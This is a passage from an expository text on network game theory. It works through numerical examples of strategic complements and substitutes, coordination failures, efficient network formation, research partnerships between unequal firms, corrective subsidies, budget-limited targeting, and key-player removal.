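Unequal links make such losses larger. In Yan's version, a link can have a different strength in each direction, and the sum of the two strengths replaces the factor 2φ. Suppose a unit of Tom's effort adds 0.4 to Ruth's marginal return and a unit of hers adds 0.1 to his. In equilibrium, her effort is 1.46 and his is 1.15. Because the strengths add up to 0.5, the planner wants an effort of 2 from each, just as in the symmetric pair. Moving from equilibrium to the planner's choice raises Ruth's payoff from 1.06 to 1.6 but lowers Tom's from 0.66 to 0.4.

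Tom would refuse this, but there are changes that both of them would accept. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The social optimum is only one such outcome, and maximising a weighted sum of payoffs gives others. For public goods, the efficiency condition in Naghizadeh and Liu's *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) is that each person's marginal cost equals her own marginal benefit plus the marginal benefits to others, each multiplied by that person's weight relative to hers. If the planner gives Tom's payoff three times the weight of Ruth's, Ruth's effort is 2.03 and Tom's is 1.47. Their payoffs are then 1.17 and 0.69, both higher than in equilibrium.

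Golub gives a test of Pareto efficiency that doesn't depend on welfare weights or quadratic payoffs. It applies where everyone would rather do a little less, and it uses the most extra effort Ruth would put in to get one more unit from Tom. In the symmetric pair, if both do 1.5, an extra unit from Tom raises her payoff by 0.375 and an extra unit of her own lowers it by 0.125, so she would add up to 3 units to get 1 from him. The same is true of Tom, so both gain if they add equal amounts. At 2, each would add exactly 1 unit to get 1 from the other. At 2.5, each would add only 0.71, and both would gain by cutting back. In a larger group, these rates form a matrix like the network matrix. If payoffs are strictly concave, an outcome in which everybody is active is Pareto efficient exactly when this matrix's spectral radius is 1. Above 1, everyone can gain if each person does a bit more, passing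 on part of the benefit she gets from the others.

### One poor equilibrium, or the worse of several

Ruth and Tom cannot close the gap in the symmetric pair just by agreeing on 2 each. If Tom keeps his word, Ruth's best response is 1.5, which gives her a payoff of 1.125 instead of 1, and Tom has the same incentive to do less than he promised. Eaton (2004), in *The elementary economics of social dilemmas*, describes a situation of this kind as in essence a prisoners' dilemma in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. A subsidy could change these incentives.

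In other games, the social optimum is an equilibrium, but players may settle on a worse one. Cooper and John discuss a model by Bryant in which output depends on the smallest contribution. Suppose Ruth and Tom each get 4 times the smaller of their two efforts, minus half the square of their own. If Tom does 2, Ruth is worse off doing either more or less. The same reasoning makes any common effort from 0 to 4 an equilibrium. Each gets 0 at effort 0, 6 at effort 2, and 8 at effort 4, which is the social optimum. An agreement to do 4 needs no enforcement, because neither wants to break it if they believe the other will keep it. But if each expects the other to do 1, both do 1.

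Cooper and John call this a coordination failure. A better equilibrium exists, but nobody can reach it by moving alone. Cooper and John were looking for what several models of unemployment from the early 1980s had in common. The models looked very different, and none relied on the usual Keynesian assumptions about rigid wages or mistaken expectations. In one, by Diamond, people can produce a good but can't consume it themselves, so they need to find somebody to trade with.

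In Cooper and John's simplified version, consuming a traded good is worth 10, and the cost of producing one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A producer meets one other person and can trade only if that person has produced too. If everybody produces whenever the cost is below 4, the chance of a trade is 40 per cent, so producing is worth 4 on average and 4 is each person's best cut-off. The same argument works for any other cut-off. The average payoff is 0.8 if everyone's cut-off is 4, and 5 if everybody always produces. The economy can stay at a low level of activity simply because people expect few trading partners.

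Clerc and Dos Santos Ferreira (2024) write in *Imperfect coordination in DSGE models* that imperfect coordination is difficult to bring into mainstream macroeconomics.

Cooper and John show that, for identical agents whose best responses vary continuously, complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for multiple equilibria. An agent's best response must also, at some point, rise at least one for one with everyone else's action. In the pair with φ = 0.25, it rises a quarter as much, so there is only one equilibrium.

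The messaging system, which costs 3 to join and gives a benefit of 2 for each friend who joins, has both problems for the same five people as before.

| Who joins | Ruth | Tom | Vera | Nina | Otto | Total | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, the smallest |
| Ruth, Tom and Vera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes, the largest |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | No |

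Ruth, Tom and Vera can move the system from 0 users to 3 by joining together, and none of them would then want to leave. Getting from 3 to 5 is harder because Otto, whose only friend is Nina, loses 1 by being on the system. He would leave, lowering Nina's payoff by 2. She would then leave too, lowering Vera's payoff by 2. Announcing a joining date would get the first three to join together, but it wouldn't keep Otto from leaving. Vera and Nina together gain 3 when everybody joins, so they could pay him to stay.

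### Which equilibrium is best

In the messaging example, the larger equilibrium is at least as good for everyone as the smaller one. A game has positive spillovers if each person's payoff rises or stays the same when others do more. Vives and Vravosinos state that in any game of complements with positive spillovers, the largest equilibrium is the best one for everyone and the smallest is the worst.

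With positive spillovers, every player does at least as well in the largest equilibrium as in any other. Everyone else's action is at least as high in the largest equilibrium, so a player who kept her action from the other equilibrium would get at least the payoff she got there. Her action in the largest equilibrium is a best response, so it gives her at least as high a payoff as keeping the old one would.

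Equilibria between the lowest and the highest cannot always be ranked. In Neary's example of six people, Ruth, Anna, Tom and Ben adopt in one equilibrium, and Ruth, Anna, Vera and Carl adopt in another. Tom prefers the first and Vera prefers the second. Cooper and John's result that all equilibria can be ranked by how much people do applies to equilibria in which identical agents all do the same thing.

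The condition on spillovers also rules out some familiar cases. Suppose two linked people get 0.6 each if both use the old technology, 0.4 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Adoption choices are still complements, but someone who keeps the old technology loses 0.6 when her neighbour switches. The largest equilibrium is for both to adopt the new technology, which leaves both worse off than if neither did.

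Even when the largest equilibrium is the best one, it can fall short of the social optimum. Cooper and John show that if spillovers are strictly positive at an equilibrium where everyone takes the same action, some higher common action is better for all. This result doesn't apply to the best equilibrium in Bryant's game, where everyone works 4 hours, because one more hour from Tom doesn't help Ruth unless she adds one too. In Diamond's model, the spillover also disappears once everyone always produces.

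### Complements with too much effort

The shortfall so far comes from good spillovers. In Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, the payoff has a separate term for pure externalities, effects on others that leave best responses unchanged, such as Tom's bad temper. Suppose each unit of effort by one member of the pair costs the other δ, so that Ruth's payoff is

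a − ½a² + 0.25ab − δb,

where a is her effort and b is Tom's. The equilibrium stays at 1.333 each. The planner takes the damage into account. The condition becomes a = 1 − δ + 0.5a, so the optimum is (1 − δ)/0.5.

| δ | Effort in equilibrium | Effort at the optimum | Payoff each in equilibrium | Payoff each at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 2 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
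| 0.5 | 1.333 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.333 | 0.4 | −0.178 | 0.04 |

In equilibrium, a unit of Tom's effort raises Ruth's payoff by 0.25 × 1.333 = 0.333 by making her effort more productive. If it also directly lowers her payoff by 1/3, the two effects cancel and the equilibrium is efficient. If the harm is larger, both work too much. At δ = 0.8, both would be better off without the project, but each still does best by working 1.333 given the other's effort.

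On the line, no single δ makes the equilibrium efficient, because people in different positions have different effects on others. At δ = 0.39, the planner wants Tom to do 1.66 instead of his equilibrium 1.714, and Ruth and Vera to do 1.44 each instead of 1.429. Tom's effort damages two people, and because each of them does less than he does, each benefits less from an extra unit of his effort than he does from an extra unit of theirs.

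Arms races are the usual example of complements with negative spillovers. Suppose a country pays 1 for a missile system and loses security worth 1 from a rival's system if it has its own, or 3 if it doesn't. If neither country buys, both get 0, and a country that buys alone gets −1, so neither wants to go first. If the rival has bought, buying brings −2 and not buying brings −3, so each wants to follow. So there are two equilibria, one where neither buys and one where both do, and both countries are worse off in the second. Cooper and John note that negative spillovers reverse the ranking of equilibria, so people prefer those with less activity. A social media site that people join mainly because their friends are on it could trap its users in the same way.

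Two people's actions can't be complements without some spillover, because if Tom's effort never changed Ruth's payoff, it couldn't change her marginal payoff either. But the spillover can have either sign, and it can vanish at the equilibrium, as it does at δ = 1/3. Efficiency holds much more widely in the class of games that Ray and Vohra's *Games of Love and Hate* studies, where each player's payoff depends on her own action and the others' payoffs, but not directly on their actions. Under some restrictions on how payoffs depend on one another, every equilibrium of these games is Pareto optimal, whether people wish each other well or ill. Roughly, this is because Tom can affect Ruth only through his own payoff, which he is already trying to raise. Co-authors don't fit this description, because Ruth benefits from Tom's hours whether or not he enjoys them.

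### The four combinations

At a smooth equilibrium, a slight increase in one person's effort has no first-order effect on her own payoff, so it changes the total payoff only through its effect on others. People therefore do too little when that effect is good and too much when it is bad, whether actions are complements or substitutes. The table uses the pair's payoff with different values of φ, which is negative for substitutes, and δ, which is negative when the pure externality is a benefit.

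| | φ | δ | Effort in equilibrium | Effort at the optimum | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, good spillovers | 0.25 | 0 | 1.333 | 2 | Co-authors, firms that compete in prices |
| Complements, bad spillovers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.333 | 1 | Arms races, conspicuous consumption |
| Substitutes, good spillovers | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | Neighbours who share information |
| Substitutes, bad spillovers | −0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.667 | Firms that compete in quantities, a shared fishing ground |

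The gap between optimal and equilibrium effort depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. In the pair, it equals the marginal spillover at the equilibrium divided by 1 − 2φ, so it is twice the spillover when φ = 0.25 and two-thirds of it when φ = −0.25. With complements, raising Ruth's effort gives the planner a further reason to raise Tom's, while with substitutes it gives a reason to hold his back.

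Most of the examples come from Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*. They point out that team production can be in either the complements or the substitutes row, depending on whether the members' skills complement or replace one another. When two firms compete on price, a firm that raises its price sends customers to its rival, so the two would earn more together if both charged more. If they compete in quantities, they would earn more together if both produced less. In either case the "optimum" is a cartel, and the planner's sum leaves out the customers' losses because they aren't players.

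Galeotti and colleagues use shared information as an example of strategic substitutes with positive spillovers. Suppose Ruth and Tom would each like 3 units of information and can use whatever the other collects. Each person's loss is half the square of the amount still missing plus half the square of the amount that person collects. In equilibrium, each collects 1 unit and so has 2. The planner would have each collect 1.2, which reduces each person's loss from 1 to 0.9. Ruth and Tom collect too little in equilibrium because each ignores the benefit to the other.

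The book that friends can lend each other doesn't belong in the same row, because its equilibria never contain too few copies. Everyone without a copy has a friend with one, so another copy would help nobody. But the wrong people can buy. Ruth and her three friends have two equilibria. The one in which Ruth buys gives the four of them 3.6 in total, while the one in which each of her friends buys has more copies but gives them only 2.8.

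Whether actions are too low or too high also depends on the direction in which we measure them. For example, if Ruth and Tom work too few hours, they take too many hours off. Potters and Suetens turn a game with positive spillovers into one with negative spillovers, without changing incentives, by measuring each player's action as its distance below the maximum.

Complements and substitutes differ more when one person can commit to her effort first. Suppose Ruth chooses her effort and Tom then responds, with no pure externality. With φ = 0.25, Ruth does best to choose 1.43, above the equilibrium of 1.333, because Tom then raises his effort to 1.36. Her payoff rises from 0.889 to 0.893 and his to 0.921. With φ = −0.25, she again chooses more than in equilibrium, 0.857 instead of 0.8, but this is further from the social optimum of 0.667. Tom cuts his effort to 0.786 and loses more than Ruth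 gains. With complements, she moves toward the social optimum even when the externality is negative. At φ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, she commits to 1.29 instead of 1.333, and Tom also reduces his effort.

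## Collaborative projects: choosing partners as well as effort

Co-authors usually choose each other, and firms choose their research partners. Suppose that people first decide whom to work with, at some cost per link, and then play the linear-quadratic game on the network they have made. With α = 1, someone who works alone gets ½ and each member of a linked pair gets half the square of 1/(1 − φ), so linking brings each of them

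½(1/(1 − φ)² − 1),

which is 0.389 at φ = 0.25. If meetings and emails cost each partner less than that, both want the link.

### How links and effort raise each other

Ruth and Tom each gain the full 0.389 from their link only when both have raised their effort to 1.333. If they link up and both keep their effort at 1, each gains φ × 1 × 1 = 0.25. If Ruth raises her effort to her best response of 1.25 and Tom stays at 1, her gain is 0.281.

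A link is worth φ times the product of the two partners' efforts to each of them, so it is worth more to people who work more. People with more links also work more, so links and effort reinforce each other, in addition to the feedback between partners' efforts. Suppose a link costs each partner 0.5. The gain from linking grows with the square of α. At α = 1.1 the gain is 0.471, which is less than the cost, so Ruth and Tom work alone and each exert effort 1.1. At α = 1.2 the gain is 0.56, so they link and each exert effort 1.6. Each partner's effort rises by 0.5, compared with only 0.133 if they had already been linked. This makes it harder to estimate peer effects from data on who works with whom, such as the co-author and patent networks in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026).

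The outcome can also depend on what people expect. Suppose Ruth and Tom choose the link and their efforts at the same time, and the link costs each of them 0.3. If each expects the other to choose an effort of 1, the link is worth only 0.281 to each, so neither wants it. If they are already linked and each chooses an effort of 1.333, the link is worth 0.389 to each, so they keep it.

### Links that are worth making but that nobody makes

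On the line of three with φ = 0.25, a link between Ruth and Vera raises their payoffs from 1.02 to 2 each, a gain of 0.98. Tom's payoff rises from 1.47 to 2, although he bears none of the cost. If the link costs Ruth and Vera 1.1 each, perhaps because they live in different cities, they won't form it. But it would raise the three payoffs by 2.49 in total, more than its total cost of 2.2. Without congestion, a new link never harms anyone outside it, so people who count only their own gains make too few links.

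The first links are the hardest to form. *Coordination and Cooperation Problems in Network Good Production* (2010) presents a four-person game, designed for the laboratory, in which a link needs both partners' consent and costs each of them the same amount. The table gives each person's payoff when efforts are in equilibrium. The last column instead gives the payoff when everyone is linked and makes the effort a planner would choose. Efforts are whole numbers.

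| Cost of a link to each partner | No links | Two pairs | Ring of four | Everyone linked | Everyone linked, planner's efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 86 | 108 | 160 | 258 |
| 30 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 100 | 198 |
| 50 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 40 | 138 |

If a link costs each partner 30, the first link is not worth making because it brings each partner only 24. The sixth link, which completes the network, brings its two partners 46 each and the other two people 20 each, though those two bear none of its cost. The empty and complete networks are therefore both equilibria, in the sense that nobody wants to drop a link or change her effort, and no two people both want to add a link. Everyone prefers the complete network, but the two people who form the first link end up worse off unless the others form links too.

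At a cost of 50, the only equilibrium is the empty network because of the efforts people choose. If everyone made the planner's efforts, the complete network would give each person a payoff of 138, nearly twice what they get alone. Equilibrium efforts reduce that payoff to 40, so nobody has a reason to build the network. A planner could subsidize links or effort, and *Network Interventions* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between the two.

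### Which networks are efficient

Suppose a planner chooses who is linked to whom and bears the cost of the links, and people then choose their own efforts. Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2016), in *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities*, show that the best network is always a nested split graph. In such a network, if Ruth has at least as many links as Tom, then everyone else linked to Tom is also linked to Ruth. The star, the complete network and the empty network all have this property. Two separate pairs do not, because people in different pairs have the same number of links but different partners. In a nested split graph, the people with the most links form a core, which is linked to everyone who has any links, and the people with the fewest are linked only to that core.

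The result covers a wide range of costs. People may differ in how costly they are to link, and total cost may rise faster or more slowly than the number of links. Moving one link from a less central person to a more central one can lower total payoff, so the natural proof, which relies on such moves, fails. Belhaj and colleagues give an example with 25 people and 59 links in which such a move helps everyone in a star and hurts everyone in a fully linked group, and the losses exceed the gains.

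Another approach is to move several links at once. If Tom is at least as central as Vera, he takes over all of her neighbours who aren't already his. Suppose the links are Ruth–Tom and Vera–Nina and φ = 0.25, so each person's effort is 1.333. After the switch, Tom works with both Ruth and Nina, and Vera has no partners.

Everyone now best responds, round by round. In the first round Vera's effort falls by 0.333, to 1, and Tom's rises by 0.333, to 1.667. Nina does not cut her effort, because her new partner was doing at least as much as the one she replaced. In the second round Ruth and Nina respond to Tom's increase, and from then on efforts only go up, so only Vera can lose.

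Tom gains more than Vera loses because an equilibrium payoff is half the square of effort, and shifting any amount from the smaller of two efforts to the larger raises the sum of their squares. In the example, Vera's payoff falls from 0.889 to 0.5, Tom's rises to 1.469, and Ruth's and Nina's each rise to 1.020. The total rises from 3.56 to 4.01.

The argument still works if Vera and Tom are linked to each other. Her lower effort pulls his down a little, but the sum of their efforts stays the same at first and his share of it grows. If Tom's links cost more than Vera's, the planner has the two exchange places before making the switch, so that the links go to the person with the lower linking cost. The switch is possible in every network that isn't nested, so only a nested network can be the best one.

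The efficient network is therefore often unequal even when its members are identical. The planner in this model maximizes the sum of payoffs, even though this leaves Vera alone.

When every link costs the same, however, the inequality disappears again. The efficient network is then either complete or empty, because links become more valuable as their number grows. With three people and φ = 0.25:

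| Links | Total payoff before link costs | Added by the last link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.49 |

If the second link is worth its cost, so is the third. More generally, if the links that one person has and another lacks are worth their cost, giving the other person the same links adds even more. The three links together add 4.5, so the complete network is efficient when a link costs less than 1.5 in total, and the empty network is efficient when it costs more. The condition that Belhaj and colleagues print would put the limit at 2, because it counts the welfare of the empty network as zero, although each person in it earns ½ from working alone.

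If two partners split the 1.2 cost of a link equally, each bears 0.6. The complete network is then efficient, and once it exists nobody wants to leave it. But the first link is worth only 0.389 to each partner, so people who add links one at a time never form any.

Networks between the two extremes can be efficient when each additional link costs more than the one before. The planner then stops adding links at some point and must arrange them well. When φ is close to zero, only short walks matter, and the best arrangement has the most two-step walks. This is the arrangement with the largest sum of each person's squared number of links. For ten people and nine links, the sum is 90 for a star and 66 for a group of five with nearly all its links. With 36 links, it is 576 for nine fully linked people with one left out, and 552 for the best star-like network. In general, it is better to make one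 person as central as possible and then the next when there are few links, and to fill in a group when there are many. Belhaj and colleagues found by simulation that at moderate numbers of links and larger φ, neither shape is always the best, and some of the best networks were complicated.

Differences in people's linking costs also lead to unequal networks, whose shape depends on which partner's cost determines the cost of a link. If it is the lower cost, for example because a good organiser can do the organising for both, the efficient network has a core of low-cost people linked to everyone. If it is the higher cost, low-cost people form a fully linked group and high-cost people have no links.

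### Forming links to become central

People who choose their own partners also tend to form nested networks. Sadler and Golub identify only a few models in which people choose both links and actions, and several of these lead to such hierarchies. In Hiller's model, people choose their efforts and propose links at the same time. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024), which reports an experiment on a version of Hiller's game, states that the equilibrium network is complete when linking costs are low, empty when they are high, and a nested split graph in between.

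*Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* leaves out the effort stage and assumes that people want to be central. Each person chooses whom to link to and pays c for each link she sponsors. The other person also benefits from the link, but pays nothing and need not agree to it. A person's payoff is a weighted count of the walks that start from her, minus what she pays for links. Longer walks never count for more than shorter ones. With weights φ, φ² and so on, the count is her Katz-Bonacich centrality without the initial 1. The count enters her payoff directly, whereas the payoff in the effort game is half the square of Katz-Bonacich centrality, so the model simplifies the two-stage problem rather than solving it exactly.

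Links are strategic complements in this game. A walk exists only if every link on it exists, so a new link completes more walks when other links are already there. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Vera have no links and φ = 0.25. Ruth gains 0.333 by linking to Tom, and another 0.381 if she then links to Vera. At c = 0.35 a single link is not worth sponsoring, but two links are, because together they bring her 0.714 and 2c is 0.7. Links between other people also raise the value of Ruth's links. If Tom and Vera are already linked, her first link brings her 0.429 and her second 0.571.

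It follows that the empty network or the complete one is always an equilibrium, and sometimes both are. If the empty network is not an equilibrium, somebody in it gains by linking to at least one person. The people she could link to are all alike, and each further link brings her at least as much as the one before, so linking to everyone is a best response. In the complete network, the others are also linked to one another, which makes each of her links more valuable, so nobody wants to drop the links she sponsors. With three people and φ = 0.25, the complete network is an equilibrium if c is at most 0.571, and the empty one is an equilibrium if c is at least 0.357.

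With more people there can be other equilibria, but in all of them the members of a core are linked to everyone and the rest have no links to each other. The proof uses an imitation argument. Suppose that Ruth sponsors some links that are worth their cost to her, and that if Nina sponsored links to the same people, she would be linked to everyone Ruth is linked to. Then for every walk that Ruth gets from those links, Nina would get one at least as short, plus some extra ones. The links would be worth more to Nina than they cost, so in equilibrium she must have them.

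For ten people with φ = 0.05 and c = 0.07, the empty network, a star and the complete network are all equilibria.

| Network | Total payoff | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | Nobody gets anything |
| Star | 0.52 | 0.483 for the centre, 0.004 for each of the others |
| Complete | 5.03 | Between 0.47 and 0.54 each, if people share the links evenly |

In the star, each of the nine outer people bears the cost of her own link and is left with almost nothing, while the centre bears no linking costs. The complete network is efficient here. As in the effort game with a constant cost per link, the efficient network in this model is always complete or empty, so any equilibrium with a core that includes some people but not all is inefficient.

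These results depend on well-connected partners being more valuable. Catalano and colleagues studied the same kind of choice in 2025 using PageRank, a measure that divides a person's influence among her links. A partner with many links then gives less influence to each, and the equilibria tend to be fragmented networks of small groups.

### Research partnerships between unlike firms

Links can also harm outsiders, or even the partners themselves, when the partners compete. In *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2026), firms first form free research partnerships, then choose how much research to do, and then compete to sell the same product. A firm's research lowers its own production cost and each partner's by the same amount. The reduction is the firm's research effort times its productivity, which is 1 for the best firms and lower for others.

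A firm wants to do more research when its partners do more and less when other firms do more, so efforts are complements between partners and substitutes otherwise. Adding partners can nevertheless reduce a firm's research, because each new partner is also a rival that receives every cost reduction the firm achieves. For a given level of sales, a firm with more partners does less research.

When a strong firm and a weak one are partners and have the same other partners, the strong firm earns less. Both have the same production cost, charge the same price and sell the same amount, but the strong firm does more research and pays for it. Heydari and colleagues call a network stable if no firm gains by ending a partnership and no two firms would both gain by starting one. They prove that the network in which all firms are partners is not stable if some firm's productivity is low enough, because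 a strong firm would gain by ending its partnership with that firm.

For example, suppose there are two strong firms and two weak ones. The most any customer would pay is 100 above the initial production cost, and research effort e costs 4e². In the clustered network, the two strong firms are partners, and so are the two weak ones. Total surplus is the firms' profits plus what customers gain by paying less than they were willing to.

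| Productivity of the weak firms | Total surplus, clustered | Total surplus, complete | Which of the two is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,121 | 5,021 | Clustered |
| 0.5 | 5,132 | 5,039 | Both |
| 0.7 | 5,166 | 5,087 | Complete |

In both the clustered and the complete network, total surplus rises as the weak firms become more productive. But if their productivity rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the strong firms become willing to work with them, the clustered network stops being stable, and surplus falls from 5,121 to 5,087. Each strong firm now shares its results with three rivals instead of one, and cuts its research effort from 3.6 to 1.0. The loss in this example is under 1 per cent, and further gains in the weak firms' productivity make up for it. If they caught up completely, surplus in the complete network would be 5,191.

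Heydari and colleagues find the same drop in simulations with six firms. In these simulations, networks between the two extremes are also stable for some productivities, with one or two strong firms partnering with everybody, and surplus falls as the number of links rises. Apart from the result on the complete network, their conclusions about stability and welfare come from computed cases, not proofs. They also define stability by changes to one partnership at a time, which leaves out groups of firms changing several together.

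More strong firms can lower surplus too, even when the firms stay clustered by type. In simulations with ten firms, where weak firms have a productivity of 0.1, surplus rises with the number of strong firms up to a point and then falls. The number of partnerships explains part of this. Two clusters of five have 20 links in total, while a cluster of eight and a cluster of two have 29, and firms in a large cluster share their results with many rivals. Heydari and colleagues also compared the clustered network with random networks that had the same number of links. The clustered network did better when about half the firms were strong and worse when nearly all or very few were, so the number of links is not the whole explanation.

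## Subsidies, targeting and the removal of key agents

In the pair with α = 1 and φ = 0.25, Ruth and Tom won't stay at the optimum of 2 each unless their incentives change. If a planner pays each of them 0.5 per unit of effort, their standalone returns rise to 1.5 and their equilibrium effort becomes 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2. The subsidy works because it equals the benefit to the other person that each of them previously ignored.

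### The subsidy that restores the optimum

On a network, the subsidy per unit of effort is s_i = φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, where the a_j are the neighbours' efforts at the social optimum. Jackson and Zenou state that the optimal efforts are a Nash equilibrium under these subsidies if 2φμ₁ < 1, so that an optimum exists. On the line with α = 1 and φ = 0.25, the optimal effort is 4 for Tom and 3 each for Ruth and Vera. Tom's subsidy is therefore 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 1.5 per unit, and Ruth and Vera each get 0.25 × 4 = 1. Ruth's best response to Tom's effort of 4 is then 1 + 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, which is her optimal effort.

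At the optimum, a_i = α + 2φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, so the subsidy also equals ½(a_i − α), and more central people get a higher rate. Jackson and Zenou's 2012 discussion paper gives it as ½(b_i − α), where b_i is Katz-Bonacich centrality with discount 2φ. Since optimal effort is αb_i, that formula is correct only when α = 1. With α = 2, the optimal efforts on the line are 8 and 6, so the subsidies should be 3 and 2, but the paper's formula gives 1 and 0.5.

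If effort also directly harms others, the planner subtracts that harm from the subsidy, which can then become a tax. If each unit of effort in the pair harms the other person by 0.5, the optimal effort is 1 each. At that level, each unit benefits the other person by 0.25 and harms them by 0.5, so the planner charges a tax of 0.25 per unit.

On the line, the subsidies cost 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 × 1 = 12, while total payoff rises by only 1.49, from 3.51 to 5. The 12 is a transfer, not a loss, but someone has to provide it. Jackson and Zenou note that the planner can calculate the cost in advance and raise the money by any tax that doesn't depend on effort. If Tom pays a fixed 6 and the others a fixed 3 each, the taxes equal the subsidies each person receives, and all three are better off than without the policy. If each pays 4 instead, Ruth and Vera end up with 0.5 each, half of what they had without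 the policy, and Tom ends up with 4. If collecting the taxes wasted more than about 12 per cent of the money, the full subsidy would lower total payoff.

To announce these rates the planner needs to know everyone's standalone return, the complementarity strength and every link.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Many planners can't afford the full subsidy. Suppose a planner has a fixed budget for payments per unit of effort and wants to maximize total effort. Jackson and Zenou report that people with the same α should then get the same rate, whatever their position. Tom does 1.2 times as much as Ruth, so raising his rate adds 1.2 times as much effort but also costs 1.2 times as much. With a budget of 12, everyone on the line gets 1.196 per unit, and total effort is 10.04. The corrective subsidies cost the same and bring total effort to 10, but they divide the effort better among people,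 and total payoff is 5 instead of 4.92. When people differ in α, those with a lower α get a higher rate.

Galeotti and colleagues study a planner who changes people's standalone returns, for example by tutoring students so that an hour of study is worth more to them. Changing a person's α by y costs y², and the total cost cannot exceed a budget C. People then play the game, and the planner wants to maximize their total payoff.

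The cost might be quadratic if each node represents a large group whose members each make a yes-or-no choice. Those who are almost indifferent need the smallest payments to switch, and each further person needs a larger payment than the one before, so the total cost grows with the square of the number who switch.

A change to one person's α spreads to everybody, so it is hard to compare ways of spending the money. Galeotti and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting every intervention into patterns that don't interact. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the network matrix, which they also call principal components. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per person, such that adding up the numbers of a person's neighbours gives the same multiple, λ, of her own number. The line of three people has three eigenvectors.

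| Pattern | Ruth | Tom | Vera | λ | Amplification at φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.55 |
| Middle | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.5 | −0.707 | 0.5 | −1.414 | 0.74 |

Suppose the planner raises standalone returns by the numbers in the top row. Each person's neighbours together then raise their effort by 1.414 times as much as she does, so each round of responses adds φλ = 0.354 times what the previous round added. The three people's efforts change in the same proportions in every round. As in the pair, the rounds add up, here to 1/(1 − φλ) = 1.55 times the original change. In the middle pattern, Ruth's rise and Vera's fall cancel out for Tom, so he doesn't respond and there is no feedback. In the bottom pattern, Tom's fall discourages Ruth and Vera while their rise encourages him, so feedback shrinks the change.

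With complements, φ is positive, so 1/(1 − φλ) is larger for patterns with a larger λ. The top pattern moves everybody in the same direction, with the largest changes for people whose neighbours also get large changes. With substitutes, the order reverses. At φ = −0.25, the factor is 1.55 for the bottom pattern, and the planner does best to encourage Tom and discourage his neighbours, or the reverse, because their reactions then reinforce one another.

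Each player's equilibrium payoff is half the square of their effort, so a pattern's contribution to total payoff depends on the square of its factor, A = 1/(1 − φλ)². On the line, A is 2.39, 1 and 0.55 for the three patterns. Any set of standalone returns is a sum of multiples of these patterns. When everyone has α = 1, it is 1.707 times the top pattern plus 0.293 times the bottom one. The planner expands each part until another unit of budget would bring the same gain in either. At that point, each part has grown by a proportion A/(m − A), where m falls as the budget grows. With a budget of 1, m is 6.48, so the top part grows by 59 per cent and the bottom part by 9 per cent. This raises the standalone return by 0.69 for Tom and by 0.51 for each of the others.

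| How the planner spends a budget of 1 | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.51 |
| All on Ruth | 6.25 |
| All on Tom | 7.02 |
| Same increase for everyone | 8.73 |
| Top pattern only | 8.792 |
| Best possible | 8.794 |

Most of the gain on the line comes from spreading the money, since many small changes cost less than one large one. Getting the proportions exactly right adds less than 1 per cent. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change, it would be best to spend everything on one person, as Galeotti and colleagues also show. That person, who on the line is Tom, need not have the highest Katz-Bonacich centrality.

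For large budgets m approaches the largest A, and the top part takes over nearly the whole intervention. The planner can then ignore people's initial standalone returns and the exact size of the budget, and just raise returns in proportion to the top pattern, which is eigenvector centrality. Galeotti and colleagues give a budget that guarantees this simple rule is nearly optimal,

C > (2S/ε) × (A₂/(A₁ − A₂))²,

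where S is the sum of the squared initial returns, A₁ and A₂ are the two largest squared factors, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. For a shortfall of 1 per cent on the line this requires a budget of 309. The guarantee is very cautious here, because at a budget of 1 the simple rule already loses less than 0.03 per cent.

The simple rule works less well when A₁ and A₂ are close, which happens when a society consists of two groups with few links between them. In the network of two groups of four joined by one link, with φ = 0.1, the top pattern has a factor of 1.49, and the next, which raises one group and lowers the other, has a factor of 1.39. If one group in such a network starts with much higher standalone returns, a planner with a small budget should favour that group. The initial difference becomes irrelevant only when the budget is large.

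If costs are still quadratic but the planner cares only about total effort, the planner should raise returns in proportion to Katz-Bonacich centrality. Tom then gets 1.2 times as much as Ruth, compared with 1.41 times under the top pattern. According to Galeotti and colleagues, the difference arises because total payoff depends on the sum of squared efforts, which increases with the variance of effort as well as its mean, so a planner who maximises total payoff also gains from inequality in effort.

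### Removing the key player

Sometimes the planner wants less activity, as with crime. Jackson and Zenou describe a model in which a person's friends' offences lower her chance of being caught, which makes offending a strategic complement. A higher expected fine lowers everyone's standalone return, but it also raises φ, because friends' protection is worth more when the penalty is heavier. The fine therefore reduces offending by less than it would if φ were fixed. Suppose two friends would each have an α of 2 without fines, and each unit of one's offending lowers the other's risk by a quarter. Doubling the expected fine from 0.5 to 1 lowers each friend's offending from 1.71 to 1.33. If φ had stayed the same, offending would have fallen to 1.14.

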